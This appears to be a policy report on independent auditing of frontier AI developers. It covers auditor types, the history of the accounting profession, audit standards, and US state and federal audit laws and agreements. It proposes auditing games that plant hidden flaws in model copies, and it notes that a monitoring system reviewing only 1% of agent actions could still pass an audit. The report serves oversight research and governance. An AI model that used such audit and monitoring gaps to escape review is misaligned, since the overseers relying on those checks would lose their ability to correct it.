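CAISI's attack drew on both conventional computer security and knowledge of AI agents. Companies usually split these skills between teams, so an outside group with both may find flaws that neither team would. However, OpenAI published this account itself, and there is no list of flaws that its staff found and CAISI missed. The case shows that a skilled outsider can add to in-house testing, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

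### Four kinds of auditor

The table applies the five conditions for a comparable audit to in-house teams and three kinds of outsider. The entries describe typical arrangements, and individual auditors can do much better or worse.

| Condition | In-house team | Embedded evaluator | Contracted auditor | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Widest, and earliest if product teams involve it in time | Close to staff access, but the company can withdraw it | Whatever the contract lists, often for a few weeks | The public product, open models, or data that a company or law provides |
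| Resources | Salaries and computing power, under pressure from launch dates | Often a few people covering a whole company | As much work as the fee buys | Little money, but often months or years |
| Skill | Best knowledge of the model | Good knowledge of frontier models; learns the company's methods on site | Strong in either company controls or AI, less often both | Often the best knowledge of a particular harm, language or group |
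| Independence | Weakest, since managers control pay and careers | Varies with funding; friendships and fear of losing access remain | Wants the next contract | Strongest, unless the company controls the data or funding |
| Effect on decisions | Can change a product before launch but often can't stop it | Can raise problems early and publish; usually no power to delay | Strong if a law or customer requires a pass | Mostly publicity after launch |

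Embedded evaluators come closest to the in-house team on access, but they may have too few resources to match its work. Gyges objected in September that METR had too few staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Two and a half full-time people could have studied one question in depth, but not the company's models, security and release decisions at the same time.

Academics rarely see a model before launch, but a researcher who has studied one harm for ten years may know more about it than anyone at the company. An in-house team could gain more from a month of that researcher's time than from adding another general evaluator.

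### A fair experiment

The ratings in the table rest on scattered cases, and an experiment could test several of them. Auditing games have already shown how to plant flaws and ask people to find them, but they haven't systematically compared in-house teams with outsiders. A suitable design might work like this:

1. Four developers each supply a nearly finished model. A neutral organiser, such as a government institute, makes 15 copies of each model, plants one flaw in each of 12 copies and leaves three unchanged.
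2. Four teams examine each developer's copies. Two consist of the developer's own staff and two of outsiders. One team of each kind gets the access that staff normally have, and the other gets only the programming interface.
3. Every team has the same hours and computing budget. Nobody who helped plant the flaws takes part, and the teams don't communicate.
4. Each team submits its findings by a deadline and states how confident it is in each one.
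5. Judges who don't know which team wrote which report count the planted flaws found and the false alarms. A separate group tries to reproduce any other problems the teams reported.

Testing in-house and outside teams at both staff and outsider levels of access would separate the effect of access from the effect of working at the company. If outsiders with staff access did as well as insiders, access would explain most of the usual gap between them. If they did worse, familiarity with the model would probably matter too. METR's pilot with four companies suggests that rival developers will sometimes accept the same outside assessor.

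The experiment needs many teams because small differences can arise by chance. Suppose one in-house team found 12 of 20 flaws and one outside team found eight. Two equally good teams that each found half the flaws on average would differ by at least that much about 27% of the time. With eight teams of each kind and 12 flaws per team, each side would make 96 attempts. If insiders found 60% of flaws on average and outsiders 40%, the experiment would detect the difference about 80% of the time. The true chance would be somewhat lower, because one team's attempts aren't independent. At 500 hours per team, the testing would take 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of one person's work.

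The planted flaws must vary in difficulty. METR made this point about Anthropic's earlier trials, in which the planted behaviours were so broad and easy to trigger that METR wasn't surprised auditors caught them. Catching them was weak evidence that the company would notice something rare or subtle. The organiser should therefore include flaws that appear only in unusual circumstances, and should use several training methods to plant the flaws.

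A second stage could measure what each team tells the public. After submitting its private findings, each team would write a public report under its normal rules, including company review and redaction. Suppose the insiders found nine of 12 flaws but published four, while the outsiders found six and published five. The public would learn more from the outsiders even though the company learned more from its own staff. Given what happened with the August risk report, this stage could matter as much as the first.

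Teams that know they are in an experiment will probably search harder than they would before a real launch, when a manager is waiting for approval. With the board's agreement, the organiser could include a few altered copies in a company's routine pre-release checks over a year without telling the safety team which ones they were. The company would have to make sure no altered copy reached customers.

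## Training, accrediting and setting standards for auditors

A company that needs an audit next month can't wait for an experiment like this, and it has no easy way to tell a skilled auditor from a merely confident one. In older fields, people rely on a profession to make that distinction. Its members pass tests of competence, follow a code of conduct and use shared methods. An outside body accredits them and can expel them, and people who lose money because of a careless audit can sue. AI auditing has only some of these safeguards so far.

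### How financial auditing became a profession

Financial auditors acquired these features over about 150 years, often after a scandal. Scottish accountants formed the first chartered society in 1854, and New York began licensing certified public accountants in 1896. The modern audit opinion, with its four possible conclusions, took shape after the crash of 1929, according to Accounting Today's *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked*. US laws passed in 1933 and 1934 required companies that sold shares to the public to publish audited accounts, and made auditors liable to investors for some false statements.

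Some of the auditing profession's shared methods are just as recent. In 1938, investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of stock and customer debts. Its auditors had never visited the warehouses, because the profession didn't yet expect them to. Soon afterwards, the profession told auditors to attend stock counts and confirm debts with customers. An AI auditor who accepts a developer's list of its models without checking it against the computing bills makes a similar mistake.

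### Enron and Arthur Andersen

By 2001, American auditors had all the elements of a profession. Yet Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest audit firms, approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that hid its debts in partnerships. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

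Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had destroyed documents as investigators closed in, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

Bass had the skill to see the problem, but Andersen had a financial reason to overrule him. Large firms also reviewed one another's quality control, but Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review, which came out weeks after Enron collapsed.

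A 2002 US law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them. The law also stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. It requires managers to assess their company's financial controls every year, and the auditors of larger companies to give an opinion on those controls. NTIA's *Financial Assurance*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, lists a similar yearly check on AI risk controls among the ideas policymakers could borrow from finance.

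The PCAOB hasn't put an end to poor auditing. Its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor lacked enough evidence for some part of the opinion. Inspectors tend to pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The rules can also be loosened. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that in June 2026, the board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control.

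### The skills an AI audit team needs

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says that checking AI takes different skills from checking accounts or ordinary software, whose auditors expect to read the code. Fathom campaigns for independent verification of AI.

| Skill | Use in an audit of the chatbot company | Where people with the skill tend to work |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation and testing | Draw out the chatbot's full hacking ability | Developers, specialist evaluators, government institutes |
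| Knowledge of the harm | Tell working attack code from plausible nonsense | Security firms, universities |
| Statistics | Work out how many failures the tests could have missed | Universities, research organisations |
| Auditing of records and controls | Trace a release decision to its sign-off | Accounting and certification firms |
| Law and standards | Decide whether the company kept a vague promise | Law firms, regulators |

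Few people have all of these skills. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. She says neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter entry requirements, but her point fits Homewood and colleagues' findings from comparing accounting firms with specialist evaluators.

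Research for the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) similarly found that all audit roles require knowledge of risks, regulation and the sector in which the system operates. Governance auditors need stronger leadership and strategy skills, while testers need deeper technical knowledge. The researchers also said that auditors must be able to judge a system's effects on society, which a technical test may not measure.

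### How many AI auditors there are and how they train

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, published in 2022 by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, was the first broad survey of the field. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was relevant to auditing algorithms, received 152 responses to an anonymous survey and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, more disclosure and a role for the people most likely to be harmed. They also recommended formal evaluation of auditors, but were more tentative about accreditation. The study came out months before ChatGPT, so it mainly describes the field before general-purpose chatbots.

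More recent figures from Britain are much larger. The UK government estimates that 12,500 people work in AI assurance there and that more than 524 companies operate in the market. But these figures include companies that sell software tools, and the government says independent assurance firms are a relatively small part of the market, so the figures don't measure how many people could audit a frontier developer.

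In the same figures, the sector's gross value added (roughly its wages plus profits) was £1.01 billion in 2024, or about £81,000 per worker. Unless the sector as a whole makes a loss, average pay must be below that, and far below what frontier developers offer experienced researchers.

Most auditors learn on the job. The UK government found that firms rely on in-house training because outside courses are expensive and not practical enough. Certificates in AI governance, cybersecurity and data science cover some of the skills, but there is no clear route into AI auditing. None of the existing certificates in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) adds that the sector has no agreed competency framework and no professional body.

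Elsewhere, officials are still discussing what to require. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

Written exams test knowledge more easily than skill. An accrediting body could instead ask candidates to find flaws planted in models, as researchers do in auditing games. Suppose the exam contains ten flaws and the pass mark is eight. A team that finds 90% of such flaws on average would pass about 93% of the time, and a team that finds 60% would pass about 17% of the time. The examiners would have to keep the models secret and replace them often.

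### What the existing standards certify

A company that advertises a certificate for "responsible AI" may have passed any of several very different checks.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers a company's management system. It requires the company to assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its AI affects people, and review its own performance. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify companies against 42001, including requirements for their auditors' competence. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations.

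| Standard or certificate | What it covers | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | Staff follow every procedure, but the chatbot's safeguards fail in 5% of attacks |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The firms that certify companies against 42001 | A competent certifier examines the procedures and never tests the chatbot |
| AEF-1 | The conditions of an outside evaluation | An independent evaluator is poor at elicitation and misses a dangerous ability |
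| Individual certificate | One person's knowledge on the day of the exam | The holder has never tested a frontier model |

None of these shows that a model is safe. Under the two ISO standards, a national body such as UKAS accredits the certifier, and the certifier checks the company's management system. Only the company's own staff, whose work the outsiders are supposed to check, have to test the model. An ISO certificate can still be useful, because a company without clear responsibilities or records is hard to audit. In 2025, UKAS was still running a pilot to accredit certifiers for ISO 42001.

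A newer product comes closer to testing the system. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certificate for which testers examine AI agents every quarter. But an agent may change several times between tests, and the certificate covers the products customers buy, not a frontier developer's unreleased models.

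### Gaps in AEF-1

AEF-1 addresses independence, the condition that Andersen failed. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have serious gaps. To illustrate them, he imagines an evaluator who leaves an AI company and gives his shares to his sister, who still works there. Their father, who invested in the company, has a charity that pays for the evaluator's work. During one evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

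According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's employment check misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 is also lenient about family and friends, and it allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It requires evaluators to disclose if a competitor owns them but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them.

Better drafting could fix most of these gaps. For example, the standard could exclude anyone who had worked for the company in the past year or was discussing a job there. Bak-Coleman's remaining objection is that an evaluator may soften a report to keep its access. That is harder to prevent with a code of conduct because the company controls future invitations, so the remedy has to be a law or a neutral body that assigns the work.

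The AI Evaluator Forum is stricter about evaluators who work inside companies. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), its open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that frontier developers should not own or govern these evaluators or do other significant business with them. A strict reading might exclude a consulting firm that also helps a developer sell its models. The forum also asks companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for one lenient evaluator's judgment to prevail.

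### Proposals for overseeing auditors

A code needs someone to enforce it, and five proposals differ on who that should be.

- David Manheim and colleagues argued in 2024, in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, that publishing separate standards can do harm, because inconsistent rules multiply and companies ignore them. They want a permanent board that keeps updating audit methods, as comparable bodies do in aviation and accounting.
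- *Outsider Oversight*, from 2022, recommends a national board to oversee auditors, including their accreditation, along with a national system for reporting incidents that would help decide what to audit.
- The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Companies would opt in to a system of fees that pays for the work.
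- The UK government chose to build a profession gradually. In June 2026, it launched a consortium under BCS, the chartered institute for IT, for an initial period of one year. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the results due in that year, which include a voluntary code of ethics, a registration process, a skills framework and guidance on what information auditors need.
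- Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Brundage leads AVERI, which former OpenAI employees founded to set standards for AI audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*.

Each proposal must address three dangers: the audited companies may write the standards, officials may finalize the standards before anyone knows what works, and there may be too few auditors to apply them.

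### Who writes the standards

Developers already publish guidance on how outsiders should assess them. The Frontier Model Forum's report covers third-party assessments "where appropriate", which lets its members decide when an assessment is appropriate. CDT, the digital rights group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

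Self-regulation would give the industry the most influence. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* reports that the Trump administration is considering a body like FINRA, which supervises American brokers and is funded by them. The Cato Institute (2026) explains that FINRA and its predecessors relied on industry participants to write the rules, inspect firms and expel offenders, while a government agency supervised them and kept control of the most important decisions. The strength of this safeguard therefore depends on the agency. An analysis in Lawfare considers several options for housing an AI version and concludes that its approach would depend on the party in power wherever it was housed.

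The plan from Brundage and colleagues better limits developers' influence over the standards, because the government approves them. It limits auditors' influence less well, since the evaluation organisations represented in the group could favour standards that suit their own methods. A board with seats for academics, consumer groups and people affected by AI would reduce this risk. Manheim and colleagues want such stakeholders involved, but their board, like the one in *Outsider Oversight*, would have the same weakness if companies or auditors filled most of the seats.

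The government would directly oversee the clearinghouse, and a developer could not pick its own auditor. This resembles the random assignment that worked in Gujarat. But Gujarat's factories had to take part, while a developer that disliked its assigned auditors could leave an opt-in scheme. The Federation of American Scientists says that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which makes government oversight a less reliable protection than it was when Congress created the PCAOB.

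The British consortium's eight founding members are mainly standards and professional bodies, and none is an AI developer, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. Developers can influence the consortium through an industry advisory group led by techUK, a trade association that wants the industry's experience to inform every part of the work. The standards bodies also have a financial interest, since certification and accreditation bring them business.

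### Standards that come too early

A rule that names a particular test can become obsolete within months. When NIST, the US standards agency, drafted its *Outline* of a standard for testing AI, it put specific methods in an appendix, partly because some of them were not yet mature.

The UK government rejected two faster routes. It didn't certify particular audit processes, such as bias audits, because it feared this would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and discourage firms from improving their methods. It also considered accrediting assurance firms, but too few suitable standards existed. Certification under Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, took six months to a year on average. Over a year, the length of task that AI can complete grows eightfold if it doubles every four months, as METR has found.

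Of the five proposals, the standards board addresses this danger most directly, because its main job would be to revise standards. But even a permanent board can be slow. The PCAOB, the model for the proposed board, adopted its new quality-control standard, QC 1000, in May 2024, and the standard is due to take effect 31 months later, on December 15, 2026, according to Hagy's *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000* (2026). Brundage and colleagues want their board to move at the pace of the private sector, but the need for government approval could slow it further. A national oversight board or the clearinghouse could also be slow to update its standards if it put detailed test methods in its accreditation rules.

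A board could avoid some of this delay by treating principles and methods separately. Rules on conflicts of interest, record-keeping and disclosure will probably still make sense in five years, so they could go through a slow public process. Methods for eliciting dangerous abilities could go in guidance that experts update every few months.

Government institutes have started to write guidance for AI evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya. In articles summarised by AISI, the Canadian institute recommends publishing an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding dangerous details, and the French institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask first whether a result would affect a decision.

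Britain's gradual approach risks producing useful standards too late. The consortium's code will be voluntary, and the government thinks it is too early to create a regulated professional body. GOV.UK now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, and a later government could abandon it.

### Too few auditors

The shortage is most serious at the frontier. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks. If ten developers each needed four studies of that size every year, the work would take 1,100 person-weeks, or about 24 people. That is few compared with Britain's 12,500 assurance workers, but each would need skills that developers pay very well for. Full audits of security, governance and every important model would take many more people.

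Strict entry rules can make the shortage of auditors worse. An expensive licence, for example, would favour large accounting firms over small specialist teams. A shortage also makes auditors harder to discipline. Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms, and when prosecutors found in 2005 that KPMG had sold fraudulent tax shelters, they settled with the firm, partly because they feared destroying another one. If there were only three or four capable AI evaluators, an oversight board would hesitate to expel one.

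Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates with endorsements for specialties, so that a security firm could qualify to examine how a developer protects its model weights without knowing biology. They also propose letting organisations with different skills form consortia. This is the most practical of the ideas for increasing the supply of auditors, because it uses people who already have some of the necessary skills.

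The clearinghouse would offer new firms steadier funding and assign them a share of audits, which could help a good team with no contacts at a developer. The UK government has promised £11 million for new assurance methods, and its skills framework could eventually lead to better courses. But new methods and frameworks don't produce experienced auditors quickly. *Outsider Oversight* and the standards board proposal do more to improve auditors' quality than to increase their number.

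Forecasts of rapid growth in the British market are too uncertain to plan around. BCS's announcement of the consortium cites government analysis projecting more than 18-fold growth by 2035, and quotes a techUK director who expects six-fold growth over the next decade.

Oversight boards could ease the shortage by requiring accreditation only for audits that a law, insurer or customer relies on. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests criteria for such assessors, including red-teaming experience, strong internal security and a "four-eyes" rule that a second person must check important work. Academics and journalists who test public products should not need accreditation. Buolamwini and Gebru had none when they published *Gender Shades*, and requiring it could have given the companies whose products they tested a reason to dismiss the findings.

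## Laws and agreements that call for outside auditors

Nearly every outside audit of a frontier developer so far has depended on the developer's consent. That began to change in 2026, when Illinois passed a law requiring these developers to hire an auditor every year and members of Congress proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require two kinds of outside check nationwide. Six companies also promised in an accord with the White House to bring in outside auditors. The European Union has more experience, having required yearly audits of large online platforms since 2023.

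The table covers the same questions for the American measures. An independent verification organization (IVO) is an outside assessor that the federal government would license.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; yearly audits from January 1, 2028 | Bill | Bill | Voluntary promise |
| Who is audited | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
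| Who selects and pays | The developer | The developer | The developer, from among licensed IVOs | The company |
| Access | Rules in the act, with protection for proprietary information | Records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The same, for continuous monitoring as well | Not specified |
| Standard | The act, including the developer's own safety framework | The developer's own safety framework | Whether the safeguards are adequate | Whether the controls work as intended |
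| Who sees the report | The public and two state offices, with redactions | The public and officials, with redactions | Federal officials in full; the public with redactions | A committee of the board |
| After a bad finding | The attorney general may sue | The US attorney general may sue | The developer must respond within 14 days; in an emergency, the government may suspend the model | The committee ensures that staff fix the problem |

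### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to hire an auditor. The state Senate voted for it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California and New York already required such developers to publish safety information, but Illinois was the first state to require an auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

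The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain each deviation, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls. This is close to what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review. The developer's framework must cover certain subjects, such as protecting unreleased model weights, but the developer decides how much to promise on each.

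The law calls for auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have technical expertise in frontier safety. Accounting has such standards, but frontier AI has hardly any, so the first few auditors will largely decide what the phrase means. Illinois also doesn't license these auditors. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers amended the bill to clarify auditors' qualifications and the content of the audit after Anthropic and others raised concerns. It is normal for a company that will be audited to comment on such rules, but this is also one way an industry can shape its own oversight.

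Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, and far less for the leading companies. Developers may worry more about publication, since they have to post a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

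The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and commission an audit start a year later. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers use the time for a trial audit. The public will probably see no required report until well into 2028.

Some companies covered by the law support it. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI endorsed the three states' nearly identical rules as the basis for a de facto national standard. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the audit as a move beyond self-reported compliance to independent verification. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, and a federal law could still override the Illinois law.

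### California and Virginia

California's two measures regulate auditors instead of developers. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that SB 813 directs the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for IVOs. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Neither measure requires developers to hire auditors or give them access, so most of the questions in the table have no answer in California yet.

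The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for both bills, sees them as complementary. The registry would make the standards harder to ignore, but without them it would be little more than a list of names. If California defines an audit broadly, a professor or journalist who tests a public chatbot for bias could have to register. A definition limited to paid work for developers would exempt them.

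Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology and science to study how the state could license IVOs and to recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* attributes the study to a Senate bill, SB 384, and adds that earlier versions of that bill would have created the licences immediately.

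If each state sets its own rules, an auditor examining a single model might need to register in California, prove her competence under Illinois law and get a licence in Virginia.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. It had five original cosponsors, including a Republican and a Democrat who helped present it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors took the bill from a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). That draft would have made every large frontier developer hire a licensed IVO. The new bill would require a simpler audit for all of them and make only the very largest hire an IVO as well.

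#### The yearly compliance audit

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts spending as well as revenue when determining which developers need a compliance audit. A start-up that earned $100 million and spent $3 billion on AI over three years would need one, although Illinois would exempt it. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own framework. Unlike in Illinois, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would make it harder for a developer to pass by promising very little.

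The access terms are better than most outside auditors have had. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, staff and systems, though it may forbid copying and note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises. Unlike METR's investigators at OpenAI, an auditor could demand whatever was reasonably necessary. The two sides could still disagree about what is reasonably necessary, and the compliance provisions contain no quick way to settle such a dispute.

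Under the bill, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting contract would count. The bill also lets the developer choose a lenient auditor and rehire her the next year, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

The drafting is inconsistent about whether the government would see the full audit report. One provision gives officials a redacted copy. Another requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under the same section to send the Under Secretary the full version. Congress would need to resolve this, because an official who sees only the redacted report can't judge whether the redactions were justified.

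A developer that broke its own framework would also be breaking the law, so an audit that found a breach would be evidence for the attorney general. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, so a developer that went 30 days without a required audit could owe $30 million.

#### Assessment by a licensed IVO

An IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, including for models that only the developer's staff use. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is.

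Suppose a model brings $20 billion a year in benefits, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 would calculate an expected loss of $1 billion and pass the model, while one that puts it at 1 in 20 would calculate $50 billion and fail it. Competent people disagree about AI risk by at least this much, and the developer would choose which of them to hire.

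The licence provides some protection against lenient auditors. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding, and submit a plan for its tests and for keeping them up to date. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO would therefore risk its licence by being lenient, but it might protect itself by recommending far more changes than it believes necessary.

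The bill also makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some limit on liability, few firms might accept the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt any of them. But the threat of lawsuits helps keep financial auditors careful, and an IVO that was merely negligent would not face it.

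Every IVO would report at least once every six months. If it delivered a report on June 1 that found a weakness, the bill's deadlines would work like this:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| June 1 | The developer and the Under Secretary receive the report at the same time |
| June 15 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do |
| June 22 | The IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough |
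| July 1 | The developer sends the opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report |

Simultaneous delivery prevents the developer from softening the report before the government reads it. The public would get less information, because the developer doesn't have to publish the IVO's opinion of June 22. Readers could learn that a weakness existed without learning whether the auditor considered the repair adequate.

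The developer must also describe its repairs, but the bill sets no specific penalty for repairs that the IVO considers inadequate. It leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. But the IVO must alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model's development, release or internal use. No in-house ethics team in the interviews by Ali and colleagues had comparable influence.

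The bill would make redactions harder to abuse than they are under METR's agreements with developers. The developer may remove only what it reasonably needs to protect, such as trade secrets or security, and must describe and justify what it removed. Officials who suspect it has removed too much can ask the Under Secretary to compare the two versions. If these rules had applied to METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, the government could have read the evidence the company withheld. Other researchers still couldn't have read it, because the bill exempts the reports from freedom of information requests.

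#### Support, objections and status

Obernolte argues that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road". His cosponsor Scott Franklin says the bill targets only the handful of companies that build the most advanced models. The Future of Privacy Forum, writing about the earlier draft, describes independent verification as a possible middle ground between companies assessing themselves and the government reviewing them directly.

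A licensing system can't make up for poor tests, however. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations that measure what assessors intend are still notoriously difficult to build, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days, perhaps before anyone knows which methods are sound enough to require.

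The effect on state laws is also contentious. The sponsors want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state laws. Their earlier draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, and the Future of Privacy Forum thought this would affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a much broader ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. If Congress overrode the Illinois law before federal audits began, developers could go a year or more without a compulsory audit under state or federal law.

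*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House by September 17, 2026, but none had reached the floor. Bills that haven't become law expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to start again. If the next Congress passed the same text on March 1, 2027, developers would have until March 2028 to hire compliance auditors. IVO assessments would start later, because very large developers would have a year from the first licence.

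### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new term for AI. They committed each company to four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
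2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

This resembles the internal audit function that Schuett recommends. If a company carried it out properly, its auditors could bypass an executive who wanted to launch on time.

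The third layer is weaker than it sounds because the company decides what its controls are meant to do, and the auditor checks only whether they do it. For example, a monitoring system designed to review 1% of agents' actions could pass the audit while leaving nearly all of them unreviewed.

Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could have its controls assessed by the firm that designed them, or agree on a scope that leaves out the major risks. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The accord also doesn't guarantee auditors access or require anyone to publish their reports.

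Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". It creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accept that laws may eventually make sense, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

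#### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force. SpaceX now appears in place of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
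| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether the company is complying |

The companies must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The hiring deadline is also a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due. The auditor may have little to check at first unless she helps write the standards, in which case she would be judging her own work.

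Four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor, agree on access and check for conflicts. Anthropic and OpenAI had arrangements with outside evaluators, so they may meet the deadline with contracts they already have. A company without such arrangements would find it easiest to choose a large firm that already works for it.

Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The task force also has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Because the promise has dates, anyone can still check it on January 1 by asking each company for its auditor's name, the scope of the work and the terms of publication.

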